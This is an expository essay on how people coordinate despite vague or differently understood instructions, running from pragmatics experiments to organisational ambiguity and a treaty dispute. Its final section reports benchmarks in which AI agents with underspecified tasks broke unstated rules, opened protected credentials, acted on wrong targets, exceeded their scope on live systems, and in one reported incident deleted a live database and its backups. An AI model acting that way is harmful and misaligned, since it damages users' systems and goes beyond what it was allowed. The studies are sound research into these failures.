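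These results come from simulations in which the players agree about the map and how much effort each step takes. If Ann had hurt her knee without Bob knowing, she might say "red" because she wanted him to fetch the circle, and he would go to the square. Some evidence suggests that people do consider who can do what more easily. Stacy and colleagues describe an experiment by Grosse, Moll and Tomasello in which an adult asked toddlers for one of two identical objects. Both were equally far from the child, but one was closer to the adult. The children fetched the object farther from the adult more often when her hands were free than when they were full. With her hands free, she could have picked up the nearer object herself.

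### Choosing to be vague

If hearers can fill gaps in this way, a speaker may do better to leave some details unspecified. *Adaptive use of vagueness to coordinate joint action* (Yu and Thompson, 2025) begins with an example of two people cleaning a house. "You take the bedrooms, I'll do the kitchen" seems more helpful than "Let's share the load", unless the house has twelve bedrooms and the split would leave one person with far more work.

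Suppose a house has ten bedrooms that take an hour each to clean and a kitchen that takes two. The specific plan takes ten hours, because one person has to clean all the bedrooms. If "Let's share the load" leads to a sensible split, they finish in six. At worst, each cleans the whole house without noticing the other's work, which takes twelve. If those are the only two outcomes, the vague plan is quicker on average as long as the chance of the worst case is below two in three. With only two bedrooms, the specific plan takes two hours and the vague plan can't be quicker.

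Yu and Thompson tested whether people recognise this difference. Forty participants saw a series of grids with two players and two items to collect, and chose a plan to send to their partner. In the specific plan, the participant would take the item closer to them and the partner would take the other. The vague plan was "We each take one item, picking the item that's reasonably close". Participants overwhelmingly chose the specific plan when it gave the better division, and usually chose the vague one when the specific plan would waste steps.

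Participants also showed how they would interpret each plan. When one division was clearly better, they overwhelmingly took "reasonably close" to mean that one. When the fairer division took more steps in total, or the two were equally good, they accepted several interpretations. They interpreted even a specific plan less consistently if following it literally would be wasteful, so precise wording doesn't always stop people from substituting what seems more sensible.

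Yu and Thompson's model, fitted to these choices, weighs the expected number of steps against the risk of a mix-up. It predicted that people would prefer the specific plan when both players were equally far from both items, since only that plan settled who should go where. But in one such grid, participants split evenly between the plans. Yu and Thompson suggest that participants may have expected each player to take the item in the half of the grid that had that player's colour, which would be a focal point.

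In a second experiment with 199 people, those who had seen more grids where the specific plan was wasteful were also more likely to recommend the vague plan to future players. However, participants in both experiments had no real partner, so the experiments didn't test whether the vague plans worked. Participants also couldn't choose to send nothing, and the vague plan may have been no better than that if both players would have seen the sensible division anyway.

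### Checking as they go

People in conversation don't have to rely on the hearer's first guess, because they can check that they have understood each other well enough to go on. This exchange is called grounding. In an example from *Grounding in communication* (1991), Alan says "my dogs" when he means his feet. He and Barbara both need to believe that she has understood this, so she has to give him some evidence as they talk.

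Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs studied how people do this in eight pairs of Stanford students. A screen separated the partners, who had identical sets of 12 abstract figures cut from black paper. One partner, the director, had the figures in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put hers in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did the task six times, with a new order each time.

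| | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | about 1 |
| Figures settled by one simple description and an "okay" | 18% | 84% |

The matchers misplaced only 2% of the figures. One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front", but by the fourth round had shortened this to "the ice skater". In one case, the partners never agreed on how to see a figure but could still identify it, and the director referred to it as "your monk" and "my machine-gun".

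Within the first round, descriptions also got shorter because each figure was easier to pick out once most of the others were in place. Directors used 4.6 fewer words with each successive position. By the sixth round the drop was only 0.4 words, although the number of remaining figures fell just as quickly. The pairs had by then agreed on short names, so even the first figures in the round took few words to describe.

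Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that speakers try to minimise the total effort that they and their hearers make. A speaker may therefore begin with a rough description, or even "what's-his-name", and let the hearer ask for more. Suppose a loose phrase takes 5 words and works 80% of the time, and clearing up a misunderstanding takes another 10. The loose phrase then takes an average of 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 7 words. If a phrase that always works takes 15 words, the loose one is better, provided that the hearer notices when he hasn't understood.

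The partners only need to believe that the hearer has understood well enough for their purposes. Someone who asks for directions to a house has to get every turn right, while a guest making small talk at a party can miss most of the details. People can accept an "okay" when the remaining risk is small enough, so they avoid the problem of the two generals, who could never be certain however many confirmations they exchanged.

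In many languages, hearers routinely ask speakers to clarify. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) compared recordings of conversations in 12 languages from 8 language families. In all of them, people who hadn't understood something could signal the problem and get the speaker to fix it, and they did so on average about once every 1.4 minutes. A hearer might say "Huh?", ask "Who?", or offer a guess such as "You mean Anna?" People preferred the most specific question they could manage, which leaves the speaker less to repeat.

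That figure counts only the problems hearers raised. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that a hearer is under pressure to accept what she hears. If she questions a description the speaker presented as clear, she may offend him or seem slow, so she may say "okay" and hope the rest will become clear later.

### How pairs settle on a language

Garrod and Anderson's experiment shows how people can come to use words in the same way without discussing what the words mean. Twenty-nine pairs of Glasgow students talked to each other from separate rooms while playing a computer game. Each player had to move through a maze but could see only their own position in it. Gates blocked some of the paths, and to open them a player had to guide their partner onto a switch that the partner couldn't see, so the two constantly had to describe where they were.

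The players produced 1,396 descriptions of positions in 56 games. Garrod and Anderson sorted these into four types and illustrated the types with descriptions of the same spot.

| Type | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Path | from the bottom right, two along and two up | 36.8% |
| Coordinates | C 4 | 23.4% |
| Line | third line from the bottom, third box from the right | 22.5% |
| Figure | top left corner of the rectangle at the bottom right | 17.3% |

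Garrod and Anderson could compare a first game with a second for 20 pairs. Both partners mainly used the same type of description in 10 pairs in the first game and in 19 pairs in the second. About six pairs would have matched by chance.

The pairs rarely arrived at a shared way of describing positions by discussing their terms. They had such discussions in only 15 games, and in nine of those only after they had already played a complete game. Even then, only 59% of their later descriptions followed the scheme they had agreed on. Garrod and Anderson think that partners usually followed a simpler rule of describing a position in the same way as the other person just had. If one said "third row, two along", the other would say "second row, three along".

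It also helped when one partner took the lead. In one game, a player used "row" for the horizontal lines of the maze, but his partner then began using it for the vertical ones. The first player switched to his partner's usage without comment. The partner later introduced pairs of numbers, and both players used them for the remaining 54 descriptions.

However, copying can hide a difference in interpretation. Garrod and Anderson note that as long as people can make sense of what their partner says, they assume that both are using the same scheme. Suppose a maze has five rows, and one player counts them from the top while the other counts from the bottom. "Third row" means the same row to both, so neither notices the difference. The first time one says "second row", the other goes to the wrong place. In a game, they will soon discover the mistake and correct it. Halpern and Kets's hearers also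 never consider that anyone could interpret an announcement differently, but they may have no chance to discover a mistake.

### Listeners who can't answer back

Outsiders can often understand the terms that pairs develop for themselves. *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chat transcripts from online versions of the figure-naming game. People who hadn't played read the messages about one figure and tried to pick it out from 12. In one experiment they were right 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% by chance. A private name such as "the ice skater" still describes the figure. Their success depended more on which figure was described than on whether the description came from the first round or the last.

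The team also tested a computer model trained to match pictures with captions. It picked the right figure 31% of the time on its own and 55% of the time with an added component trained on descriptions from these games.

In another experiment, Boyce and colleagues chose ten games in which the players had developed especially unusual terms, and 196 people each read through one of them. Reading the descriptions in their original order, rather than shuffled, multiplied the odds of choosing correctly by about 2.2, which would raise a 50% success rate to about 69%. Taking part in the original game made a larger difference. Players had about 4.4 times the odds of outsiders who read in order, so where those outsiders would be right two times out of three, players would be right about nine times out of ten.

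Feedback accounts for only part of this difference. The descriptions were meant for the original players, and Boyce and colleagues warn that these players may have tried harder than the outsiders. But the outsiders who read in order had seen all the same messages, so information alone doesn't explain why they did worse. A player who is confused by a description can ask about it, while an outsider gets help only if someone else asked about the same thing.

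A lack of feedback affects speakers too. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite experiments by Krauss and Weinheimer in which people who repeatedly referred to the same figure shortened their descriptions less when talking into a tape recorder. This seems sensible, since a speaker who gets no reply can't tell when listeners would understand a short name. But it means she keeps using long descriptions that they may no longer need.

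Written replies don't fully replace talking. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs describe a study by Cohen in which one person told another how to assemble a water pump, either by phone or by typing. Pairs using either method checked their understanding, but those on the phone did so in smaller steps. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* divides a repair into the trouble in understanding, someone's attempt to raise it, and its resolution. On Reddit, people often start repairs that nobody completes.

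### A note with no reply

If the manager leaves her note, "Tidy up the report before Friday," and boards a long flight, her assistant can still use the situation to work out what she means, but neither of them can check that he has understood. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs suggest that this changes the writer's responsibility from making sure that her reader has understood to writing something he should be able to understand.

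A loose phrase that suits conversation may then be a bad choice. If the 5-word phrase works 80% of the time, the other 20% of uses now lead to a wrong action instead of a question. The 15-word phrase avoids that one in five chance with 10 more words, so it is worth writing if a mistake would be worse for the manager than writing 50 words. It almost certainly would be if the assistant rewrote the wrong chapter.

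She doesn't have to spell out everything, though. An explanation such as "The client reads it on Friday and mainly cares about costs" gives no instructions, but it helps the assistant decide which chapter to start with, how formal the headings should be and whether the appendices matter. It works like the shared goal in the Imagined We model. It helps less with limits, because the assistant can know exactly what the client wants and still not know whether he may delete a paragraph. She has to state the limits separately. She should also avoid shorthand from conversations he wasn't part of, even if it is clear to everyone who was.

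If there is time for one reply before she boards, she should ask him what he plans to do. He could reply "Okay" even if he had misread her note, but if he writes "I'll fix the headings and leave the text alone," she can see the misunderstanding while there is still time to correct it.

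## Can an organisation act together while its members read its words differently?

The manager can ask one assistant what he plans to do with her note, but the head of an organisation with five hundred employees can't check how each of them understands "put the client first". Most employees will never compare their interpretations with each other either. Many organisations still work reasonably well.

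Researchers disagreed about how much shared meaning people need before they can organise. Donnellon, Gray and Bougon (1986) argued in *Communication, Meaning, and Organized Action* that members of a group can act together despite interpreting things differently, as long as their interpretations lead to the same action. They called this *equifinal meaning*.

Suppose the manager's whole team agrees that the report must be "ready for the client". The analyst thinks this means that the figures are right, and the designer thinks it means that the pages look professional. Both conclude that they should drop their other work and stay late on Thursday, so their interpretations are equifinal for that decision. At nine in the evening, there is only time to recheck a table or redraw it. Their interpretations are no longer equifinal, because the analyst would recheck the table and the designer would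 redraw it. Similarly, Ann and Bob's readings of "extreme" were equifinal on a mild day but not at 32 °C.

Donnellon and colleagues identified four ways in which communication creates and sustains equifinal meaning: metaphor, logical argument, affect modulation and linguistic indirection. The team could use any of these when deciding whether to tell the client that the report will be late. A metaphor such as "we're not a sausage factory" may appeal both to someone worried about quality and to someone tired of long hours. A logical argument, such as "if we rush we'll make mistakes, and mistakes will lose us the client", can bring them to a conclusion that each already wanted for other reasons. Affect modulation means stirring up or calming people's feelings, so that they agree something must be done without agreeing why. Linguistic indirection means hinting, as in "Friday may be ambitious",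 which lets everyone accept the delay without saying whose fault it is.

If a group can act on different interpretations even once, organised action doesn't require full agreement. But members who act together once may disagree about the next decision. If the client offers to take an unpolished report on Friday, the tired colleague will probably accept and the one who cares about quality will not.

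### Why a manager might choose to be unclear

Two years earlier, the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg had argued in *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984) that managers often do better by being ambiguous. He pointed out that people in organizations have several, often conflicting goals, so clarity isn't a sensible standard for judging everything they say. He called the deliberate use of ambiguity to achieve one's goals *strategic ambiguity*.

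*Ambiguity in Organization Theory* (Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara, 2023) explains that Eisenberg thought ambiguity arises between a speaker and a hearer, not just from imprecise wording. A message is clear to the extent that the speaker has narrowed its possible interpretations and the hearer's interpretation matches what the speaker intended. On this view, a long and detailed message can still be ambiguous.

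He gave three uses for it. The first, which he called "unified diversity", lets people who disagree about details support the same abstract goal. Cappellaro and colleagues describe a study of the word "sustainability" in New Zealand government documents meant to guide the development of biotechnology. The word helped the government present its message of change coherently. A farmer, a conservationist and a biotechnology company could all favour sustainable biotechnology while having different ideas of what it would involve.

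The second use is to make change easier. If an organisation's goals are loosely worded, its members can adapt to new priorities while feeling that they still work for the same place. People also tend to interpret a vague goal in their own terms, so they feel closer to whoever announced it. *Strategic ambiguity in communicating public sector change* (2002), a case study of New Zealand's major science-funding agency, adds that ambiguity may encourage more varied actions and creative responses. This is plausible for an agency that doesn't know which research will succeed. It may want applicants to interpret its aims differently, much as the ten drivers crossed the river faster when they didn't all interpret "heavy traffic" the same way.

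The third use is to protect people who already have power or credibility. A manager who tells her assistant to "be bold with the chapter on costs" can take credit if the client likes the result and say she never meant that if the client doesn't. The assistant has to interpret her words and bears the risk of getting them wrong. A summary in the Institute for PR's *Ambiguous Communication* describes a 1996 study by Annette Markham of a small design company where management communicated ambiguously. It raises the concern that employees may not feel free to voice their own views when someone has authority over them. If they don't, the manager's interpretation is the only one that counts, even though her words allow others.

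### What the trappers had to write down

People who want different things can also cooperate through something they all use. In 1989, the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer called such things *boundary objects*. They are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, but stable enough for all the groups to recognise as the same thing. They can be physical things, maps, forms or ideas.

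Their case was the early history of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted animal specimens to study how the environment shapes evolution. Amateur naturalists wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife before it disappeared. Trappers wanted payment, and the university's administrators wanted an institution that would bring it prestige. A preserved squirrel could satisfy all of them, although it meant something different to each.

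Grinnell gave collectors strict instructions for preserving animals and recording where and when they had caught them. A trapper could follow these without knowing or caring about Grinnell's theory. But even a well-preserved skin would have been almost useless to Grinnell without a record of where the animal had lived.

In the museum Star and Griesemer studied, groups could cooperate while disagreeing about why a squirrel mattered because they had agreed on precisely what its label must record. The case therefore does not show, as is sometimes claimed, that a loosely understood object is enough for cooperation. Organisations that use strategic ambiguity often leave out this agreement on specifics.

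### Merging two private languages

In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), Weber and Camerer tested what happens when people who learned to communicate in separate groups have to work together. They used a version of Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's figure-naming task and treated a pair's shared shorthand as a very simple form of company culture.

Two pairs of students took part at a time, each pair acting as a firm with a manager and an employee. Everyone had the same 16 pictures of office scenes. In each round, the experimenters indicated eight of them to the manager in a certain order, and the manager described them so that the employee could pick the same eight in the same order. Each earned $1 per round, less a third of a cent for every second they took. They played 20 rounds, swapping roles after each one.

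One pair first described a picture by listing two men in ties, a woman with short blond hair and two computers that seemed to show PowerPoint charts, but eventually called it just "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". One pair named a picture "Uday Rao", after a professor who had taught them both and looked like someone in it.

The experimenters then merged the two firms. One manager stayed on and spoke to two employees at once, one from each of the original pairs, for 10 more rounds. The fourth person dropped out. Weber and Camerer ran 11 of these sessions.

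| Stage | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| First round | 249 seconds |
| Tenth round | 95 seconds |
| Last round before the merger | 48 seconds |
| First round after the merger | 130 seconds |
| First five rounds after the merger | 111 seconds |
| Next five rounds | 61 seconds |

All 11 firms were slower in the five rounds after the merger than in the five before it. Having a second employee doesn't seem to explain this, because in five further sessions, groups of three who had worked together from the start were as fast as the pairs. The merger also slowed the employee who already knew the manager's shorthand. In the first round after the merger, that employee took 114 seconds and the newcomer took 146. By the fourth round, both took about 80.

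The merged firm saved labour by using three people instead of four, but only after a slow start. In their last five rounds before the merger, the two pairs averaged 52 seconds per round, so they used 4 × 52 = 208 seconds of people's time to solve two sets of pictures. Three people would match that by taking 69 seconds. The merged firm averaged 333 seconds of people's time per round in its first five rounds and 183 in the next five. At that later speed, it would have needed 30 rounds in all to make up for the slow start. The merger was therefore a bad idea for anyone who needed results quickly, but it might have saved labour overall if the firm had kept going for longer.

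Before the merger, participants saw how long both pairs had taken in every round and predicted how the new firm would do. They expected it to average 69 seconds, its break-even time, but it averaged 86. Of the 43 predictions Weber and Camerer counted, 33 were too optimistic, even though everyone had spent the past 20 rounds learning how long it takes to build a shared vocabulary.

They also blamed each other. On a nine-point scale comparing colleagues with an average student, the newcomers had rated their old manager 6.7 but rated the new one only 4.8. Employees who stayed with their manager rated the manager 7.3 and the newcomer 6.2, even though they recognised that the newcomer had a harder task. In one session, the manager kept calling a picture "coffee mugs", but several pictures had mugs in them and the newcomer knew this one as "cupboard in back". When she asked if there was a cupboard,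 which there was, the manager answered, "I don't know, just look for the coffee mugs!"

These participants had the same interests and could say whatever they liked, so the experiment isolates the difficulty caused by different private languages. It is also an unusually demanding test, because every name had to identify one picture out of sixteen and a near miss didn't count. Weber and Camerer suggest that the richer cultures of real companies would cause even more conflict. That may be true, but much of what people say in a real company doesn't require anyone to pick out one exact item.

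### When a plan has to be paid for

A strategic plan can go for months without requiring that kind of choice. *The Double Edge of Ambiguity in Strategic Planning* (Abdallah and Langley, 2014) studied one in a cultural organisation. Cappellaro and colleagues report that the plan often used the word "relevance", sometimes about the organisation as a whole and sometimes about what it produced. At first, the ambiguity helped, because members could act on their own interpretations. Over time, it led to internal contradictions, and the organisation took on too much.

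A vague goal can win support from departments that then compete for the same money. Suppose a museum with $200,000 to spend promises in its plan to become "more relevant". The education department plans school visits, the curators plan an exhibition of living artists, and the events team plans late openings. Each project costs $100,000. All three departments are doing what the plan asks, with the enthusiasm the director hoped for, but there is only enough money for two projects. The plan gives no reason to choose one over another, and each department can fairly say that the director promised to support it.

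The museum now has the same kind of problem as the assistant who had to shorten fourteen pages to under ten without cutting anything. Together, the plan's readers believe it promises more than the museum can deliver, although no single sentence in it is contradictory. Abdallah and Langley think an ambiguous strategy may contribute to its own collapse in this way, after which the organisation writes a new one.

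People may also preserve an agreement by never acting on it. *Escalating Indecision* (Denis and colleagues, 2011) describes how participants planning the configuration of a group of large teaching hospitals made, unmade and remade their decision for many years, with little result until they finally began to move towards carrying it out. More research doesn't necessarily end such a cycle. Cappellaro and colleagues distinguish uncertainty, which people can partly reduce by gathering facts, from ambiguity, which they can reduce only by finding a way to interpret the facts. For example, the members of a hospital group could know exactly how many patients they have and still not agree on what kind of hospitals they want to run.

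In the argument over American power lines that Blume and Board cite, some words had "opposite meanings" for different people. Everyone might agree that the beneficiaries of a new line should pay for it. Suppose the line gives the east cheaper electricity and the west fewer blackouts. If only lower prices count as a benefit, the east pays the full cost, but if reliability counts too, the west has to pay a share. The two regions could therefore agree on the principle and discover their disagreement only when the cost has to be divided.

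Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) contrast researchers who consider ambiguity an obstacle to collective action with those who consider it a resource. Both groups could be right if they are observing different stages of the same agreement. In the museum, ambiguity brings the departments together while they draw up their plans, then divides them at the budget meeting.

### A treaty with two texts

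Governments sometimes sign agreements that they interpret differently. In May 1889, Italy and the Ethiopian emperor Menelik II concluded a treaty at Wuchale, with one text in Amharic and one in Italian. The Amharic version of Article 17 said that Menelik could use the Italian government in his dealings with other powers. In the Italian version, he agreed to do so, and Italy took this to mean that he had to. Under Italy's reading, Ethiopia had given up control of its foreign policy and become an Italian protectorate.

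For several months, the two governments could act on the rest of the treaty without discovering the problem. Then Menelik wrote directly to European rulers, including Queen Victoria, to announce his coronation, as the Amharic text allowed. Britain replied that he should communicate through Italy, which the Italian text required.

Menelik protested, but Italy wouldn't give up its interpretation. He renounced the treaty in 1893, and the dispute led to war. The Ethiopian army defeated the Italians at Adwa in March 1896, and that October a new treaty annulled the old one and recognised Ethiopia's independence.

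Historians disagree about whether the Italian negotiator created the discrepancy on purpose. Neither version was especially vague, and a reader of one would have had little reason to suspect that the other differed. This fits Eisenberg's view that ambiguity arises between people and not just in their wording. The treaty also contradicted itself, because its two versions left Menelik both free to write to Victoria and obliged not to.

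Two governments that know about this risk can agree that one language version prevails if the texts differ. Such an agreement would have forced Menelik and the Italians to settle Article 17 before signing, or at least they would have known who would win the argument. But it wouldn't help the parties to the power line, because they all use the same English word.

The treaty was only one cause of the war, since Italy wanted an empire in East Africa and might have fought for one anyway. A clearer text might have ended the negotiations in 1889. But the disagreement over Article 17 gave Italy a legal claim that Menelik had never knowingly accepted, and other governments had begun to act on it before he could object.

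### How likely is the difference to matter?

These cases suggest that differing interpretations are harmless until an action depends on the difference. The trappers and Grinnell never had to agree on why a squirrel mattered, and the museum's departments didn't have to agree on "relevant" until the money ran short. The merged firms had to agree from the start, because every word determined which picture to choose.

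People who notice a difference therefore have to decide whether to settle it now or hope that it never comes up. Suppose cooperating is worth 10 to two organisations. If they insist on settling what a clause means before they sign, there is a 30% chance that they will fall out and get nothing, so their expected gain is 7. If they leave the clause vague, they can start at once, but they will lose 20 instead of gaining 10 if a case arises on which their interpretations conflict. If the chance of that is *q*, leaving it vague is worth

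10(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 10 − 30*q*,

which is better than 7 as long as *q* is below 10%.

The loss is often greater if people discover the disagreement late, after they have hired staff, promised money or told other governments about the agreement. If the loss rises to 60, leaving the clause vague is worth it only when *q* is below about 4%. A loose mission statement may pass this test, since few decisions depend on its exact wording, but a loose job description probably won't, because employees use it every week to decide who does what.

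The calculation only helps people who know they disagree. The merged firms' employees underestimated the difficulty even after seeing both pairs' results, and Menelik apparently did not know there was a difference. Asking people to define their terms may not reveal a disagreement, because the museum's departments could all agree on a definition of "relevant" as vague as the word itself. It would be more useful to ask each department, before any of them spends money, which project it would drop if there were money for only two.

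## What does an AI agent do with an underspecified task?

An AI agent may finish a task within minutes, before anyone has discussed what the instructions mean, whereas the museum's departments had months to find out that they disagreed about what "relevant" meant.

No instruction covers everything. A homeowner who hires a painter for her kitchen can't foresee every choice he will face, and describing those she can would take more time than the job justifies. Writing down some terms would also be useless, because no court could check whether he had kept them. Economists call agreements with such gaps incomplete contracts, and much of their work on them concerns who gets to decide what the contract leaves open. When someone delegates a task, whoever does the work usually decides, at least until someone looks at the result.

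Such contracts mostly work anyway, because law and culture supply the terms that the homeowner left out. The painter covers the floor without being told to because the customs of his trade require it, a court would probably side with her if he ruined her tiles, and he wants her neighbours to hire him too.

An AI agent has no local reputation to lose, and nobody can sue it. It may have learned from its training text that painters cover floors, but it still has to recognise that this unwritten rule applies to its current job. If it can't infer a missing term, it has to ask. Economists warn that paying people for the easily measured part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. Developers run the same risk if they train agents mainly to finish tasks, since an agent can finish a task while breaking an unwritten rule.

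### Forty-eight tasks in seven versions

Huang and colleagues separated these two outcomes. They adapted 48 practical tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or repairing a broken network, and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. They tested two versions of GPT-5.6, two of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3, each with four different harnesses (the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions). They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. Agents that asked questions received no answers.

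| Version of the task | Finished | Kept within the limits | Both | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106,900 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126,700 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119,500 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,100 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125,900 |
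| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,100 |

Unclear goals reduced the share of finished tasks by 57.2 percentage points, averaged over the versions with an ambiguous goal and those with no goal. Some of this drop came from agents that correctly stopped to ask what the user wanted, which counted as not finishing. In one task, the complete request was to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The ambiguous version asked for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with no goal named the file and listed some restrictions but didn't say what to do.

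Unclear context had nearly as large an effect, lowering completion by 51.3 points. It also increased token use the most. Agents used 62% more tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than with complete instructions, probably because they had to find and compare possible sources. In a task about sales figures, for example, the complete version identified the authoritative source, while the ambiguous one only mentioned the available sources. With one combination of model and harness, agents consulted irrelevant sources in 75.3% of runs when the context was ambiguous and in 1.2% when it was complete.

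Unclear constraints lowered the completion rate by only 2.1 points, but they lowered the share of runs that kept within the limits by 73.0 points. Among finished tasks, the share that had broken a rule rose from less than 1% with complete instructions to more than half with ambiguous constraints. This is the most worrying result, because the user gets no warning. An unclear goal usually leaves her with no finished work, so she knows that something went wrong. But when the constraints are unclear, she gets the meeting schedule she wanted and has no reason to check how the agent produced it.

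The 0% in the last row shows that agents didn't recover a rule that the user had removed. The complete version of the scheduling task included a rule against opening protected profiles or validation packets. The version with missing constraints dropped this rule and encouraged agents to use any readiness or validation material that seemed useful. Its tool descriptions also left out the fact that the packet contained protected credentials. A human assistant would probably have opened the packet too, so the result doesn't show that the agents were reckless.

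The results also show that one success with an ambiguous goal is weak evidence that the agent will succeed again. When the goal was ambiguous, 39.7% of the combinations of task, model and harness succeeded at least once in three runs, but only 10.8% succeeded all three times. With complete instructions, the figures were 85.0% and 67.0%.

A person delegating an underspecified task also can't choose an agent by how well it follows complete instructions. Of the five models Huang and colleagues tested, the two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates on the complete versions of the tasks, but they ranked fourth and fifth on average across the underspecified versions.

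### How much does a question recover?

An agent that detects missing information can ask the user for it. Pu and colleagues measured how much asking helps by removing one or two pieces of information from tasks that agents could usually complete. They made 285 variants from three existing sets of tasks and ran five models on them, with and without a tool for asking the user. Another language model simulated the user. It was given the missing information and answered only questions about it.

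The table shows results for four of the models on 100 tasks that required agents to use a range of online tools. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Complete instructions | Underspecified, no questions | Underspecified, with questions | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
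| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Asking questions recovered between about two fifths and two thirds of the performance lost to missing information. It helped most models much less on the other sets of tasks, adding between 4 and 7 points in simulated office work. In software repair, Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the underspecified tasks whether or not it could ask, and it asked in only 11% of runs. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask. Code often contains clues about what a programmer wanted, which may explain why Sonnet did so well without asking, but GPT-5.2's gain suggests that it couldn't find everything it needed in the code.

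An agent also has to notice that something is missing. With one piece of information removed, being able to ask questions raised Opus 4.5's success rate on the online-tool tasks from 60.5% to 73.7%. With two pieces removed, it raised the rate from 38.7% to 80.6%. When they could ask, four of the five models scored higher on the tasks with more information missing. Larger gaps may be easier to notice, though the comparison isn't clean because the tasks were different.

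Vague wording can make a missing detail harder to notice. Pu and colleagues sometimes replaced a detail with a phrase such as "the file" instead of deleting it, and found that agents then often made a confident but wrong assumption. When the detail was deleted altogether, agents were more likely to realise they needed to ask.

Huang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When nobody answered their questions, agents did worse with missing goals than with ambiguous ones. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues took every run in which an agent had asked a question and replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. By this estimate, answers would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% with missing goals and from 25.0% to 31.6% with ambiguous ones, reversing the order.

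In the same estimate, success on tasks with missing constraints rose only from 0% to 3.2%. An agent that doesn't know about a rule can carry on to the end without asking, whereas one with no goal can't get far. The estimate is also optimistic, because it assumes that a single question gets the user to supply everything missing, and it doesn't account for any rule the agent broke before asking.

Questions also take up the user's time. Pu and colleagues varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user's availability and measured its average progress through the online-tool tasks. Average progress was 39.3% when the model couldn't ask questions.

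| What the agent knew about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing about availability | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 points |

The agent seems to have asked its most useful questions first. It asked 142 more questions when it thought the user was waiting than when it thought she was very busy, and the extra questions brought, on average, less than half as much progress as the others. When the user invited questions, the agent asked 80 more than when she said nothing about her availability, but made only 2.3 points more progress. A user who values her time should probably not encourage every question, but she also loses some progress by telling the agent that she is busy.

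Real users may be less helpful than the simulated one, which always knew the answer. A manager who asks for a sales report may not know which of two databases is authoritative. Agents sometimes asked questions badly, most often by combining several into one.

### Deleting the wrong thing

The simulated user could always fill a gap before the agent did any harm. But agents that run commands on live systems can destroy things if they guess wrong. In 2026, an agent working on a company's test system reportedly deleted the live database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that depended on them.

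In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often this kind of mistake happens. They built 69 families of software operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of a codebase, restarting a service or silencing an alert. Each family had one correct action and fixed tools and files, but the instructions varied in how clearly they stated what the user wanted, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect only a contained area or a shared, live system. There were four levels of each kind of clarity and two levels of risk, so each family had 32 instructions, for a total of 2,208.

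One study tested five combinations of model and harness, and checked what had changed on the system after every run. The agents didn't need approval for individual commands. They overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the combination, by acting on the wrong target or by doing more than the task required. In many runs the agent didn't act, and among the runs in which it did, the share was 55.8% to 67.8%.

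| What varied in the instruction | Correct actions at the clearest or safest level | Correct actions at the vaguest or riskiest level |
|---|---|---|
| Which object to act on | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| What the user wanted done | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| How far a mistake would spread | 42.4% | 43.0% |

These percentages again include only runs in which the agent acted. When only one object fitted the instruction, the agent could often work out what the user wanted. But when the instruction said something like "the old one" and several objects fitted, the agent acted on a wrong one three times out of four. An agent that deletes the first plausible branch gets no sign that it has chosen wrongly, just as Bob got none when he threw out Ann's blue books.

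A careful agent should act less often when a mistake would do more damage, but these agents acted almost as often when the possible damage wasn't contained (64.0% of runs) as when it was (65.5%). They did ask more questions when the target was unclear. Ji and colleagues suggest this is because several matching objects give an agent something specific to ask about, while danger alone doesn't.

Agents sometimes went beyond the intended limits of a task even when they chose the right target. They exceeded the scope in 59.8% of runs involving deployment and network traffic and 77.2% of those involving infrastructure and monitoring. In the other seven areas, the rate was no higher than 37.6%. A change to a shared setting can affect every service that uses it, so an agent can correctly identify the service the user meant and still disrupt the others.

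The harness made a large difference to how often an agent asked for clarification. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's own Codex harness and in 10.5% with OpenCode. With OpenCode, it often wrote a plan or did a trial run, which gave the user neither a result nor a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked often with both harnesses it used, and DeepSeek V4 asked in only 1.7% of runs.

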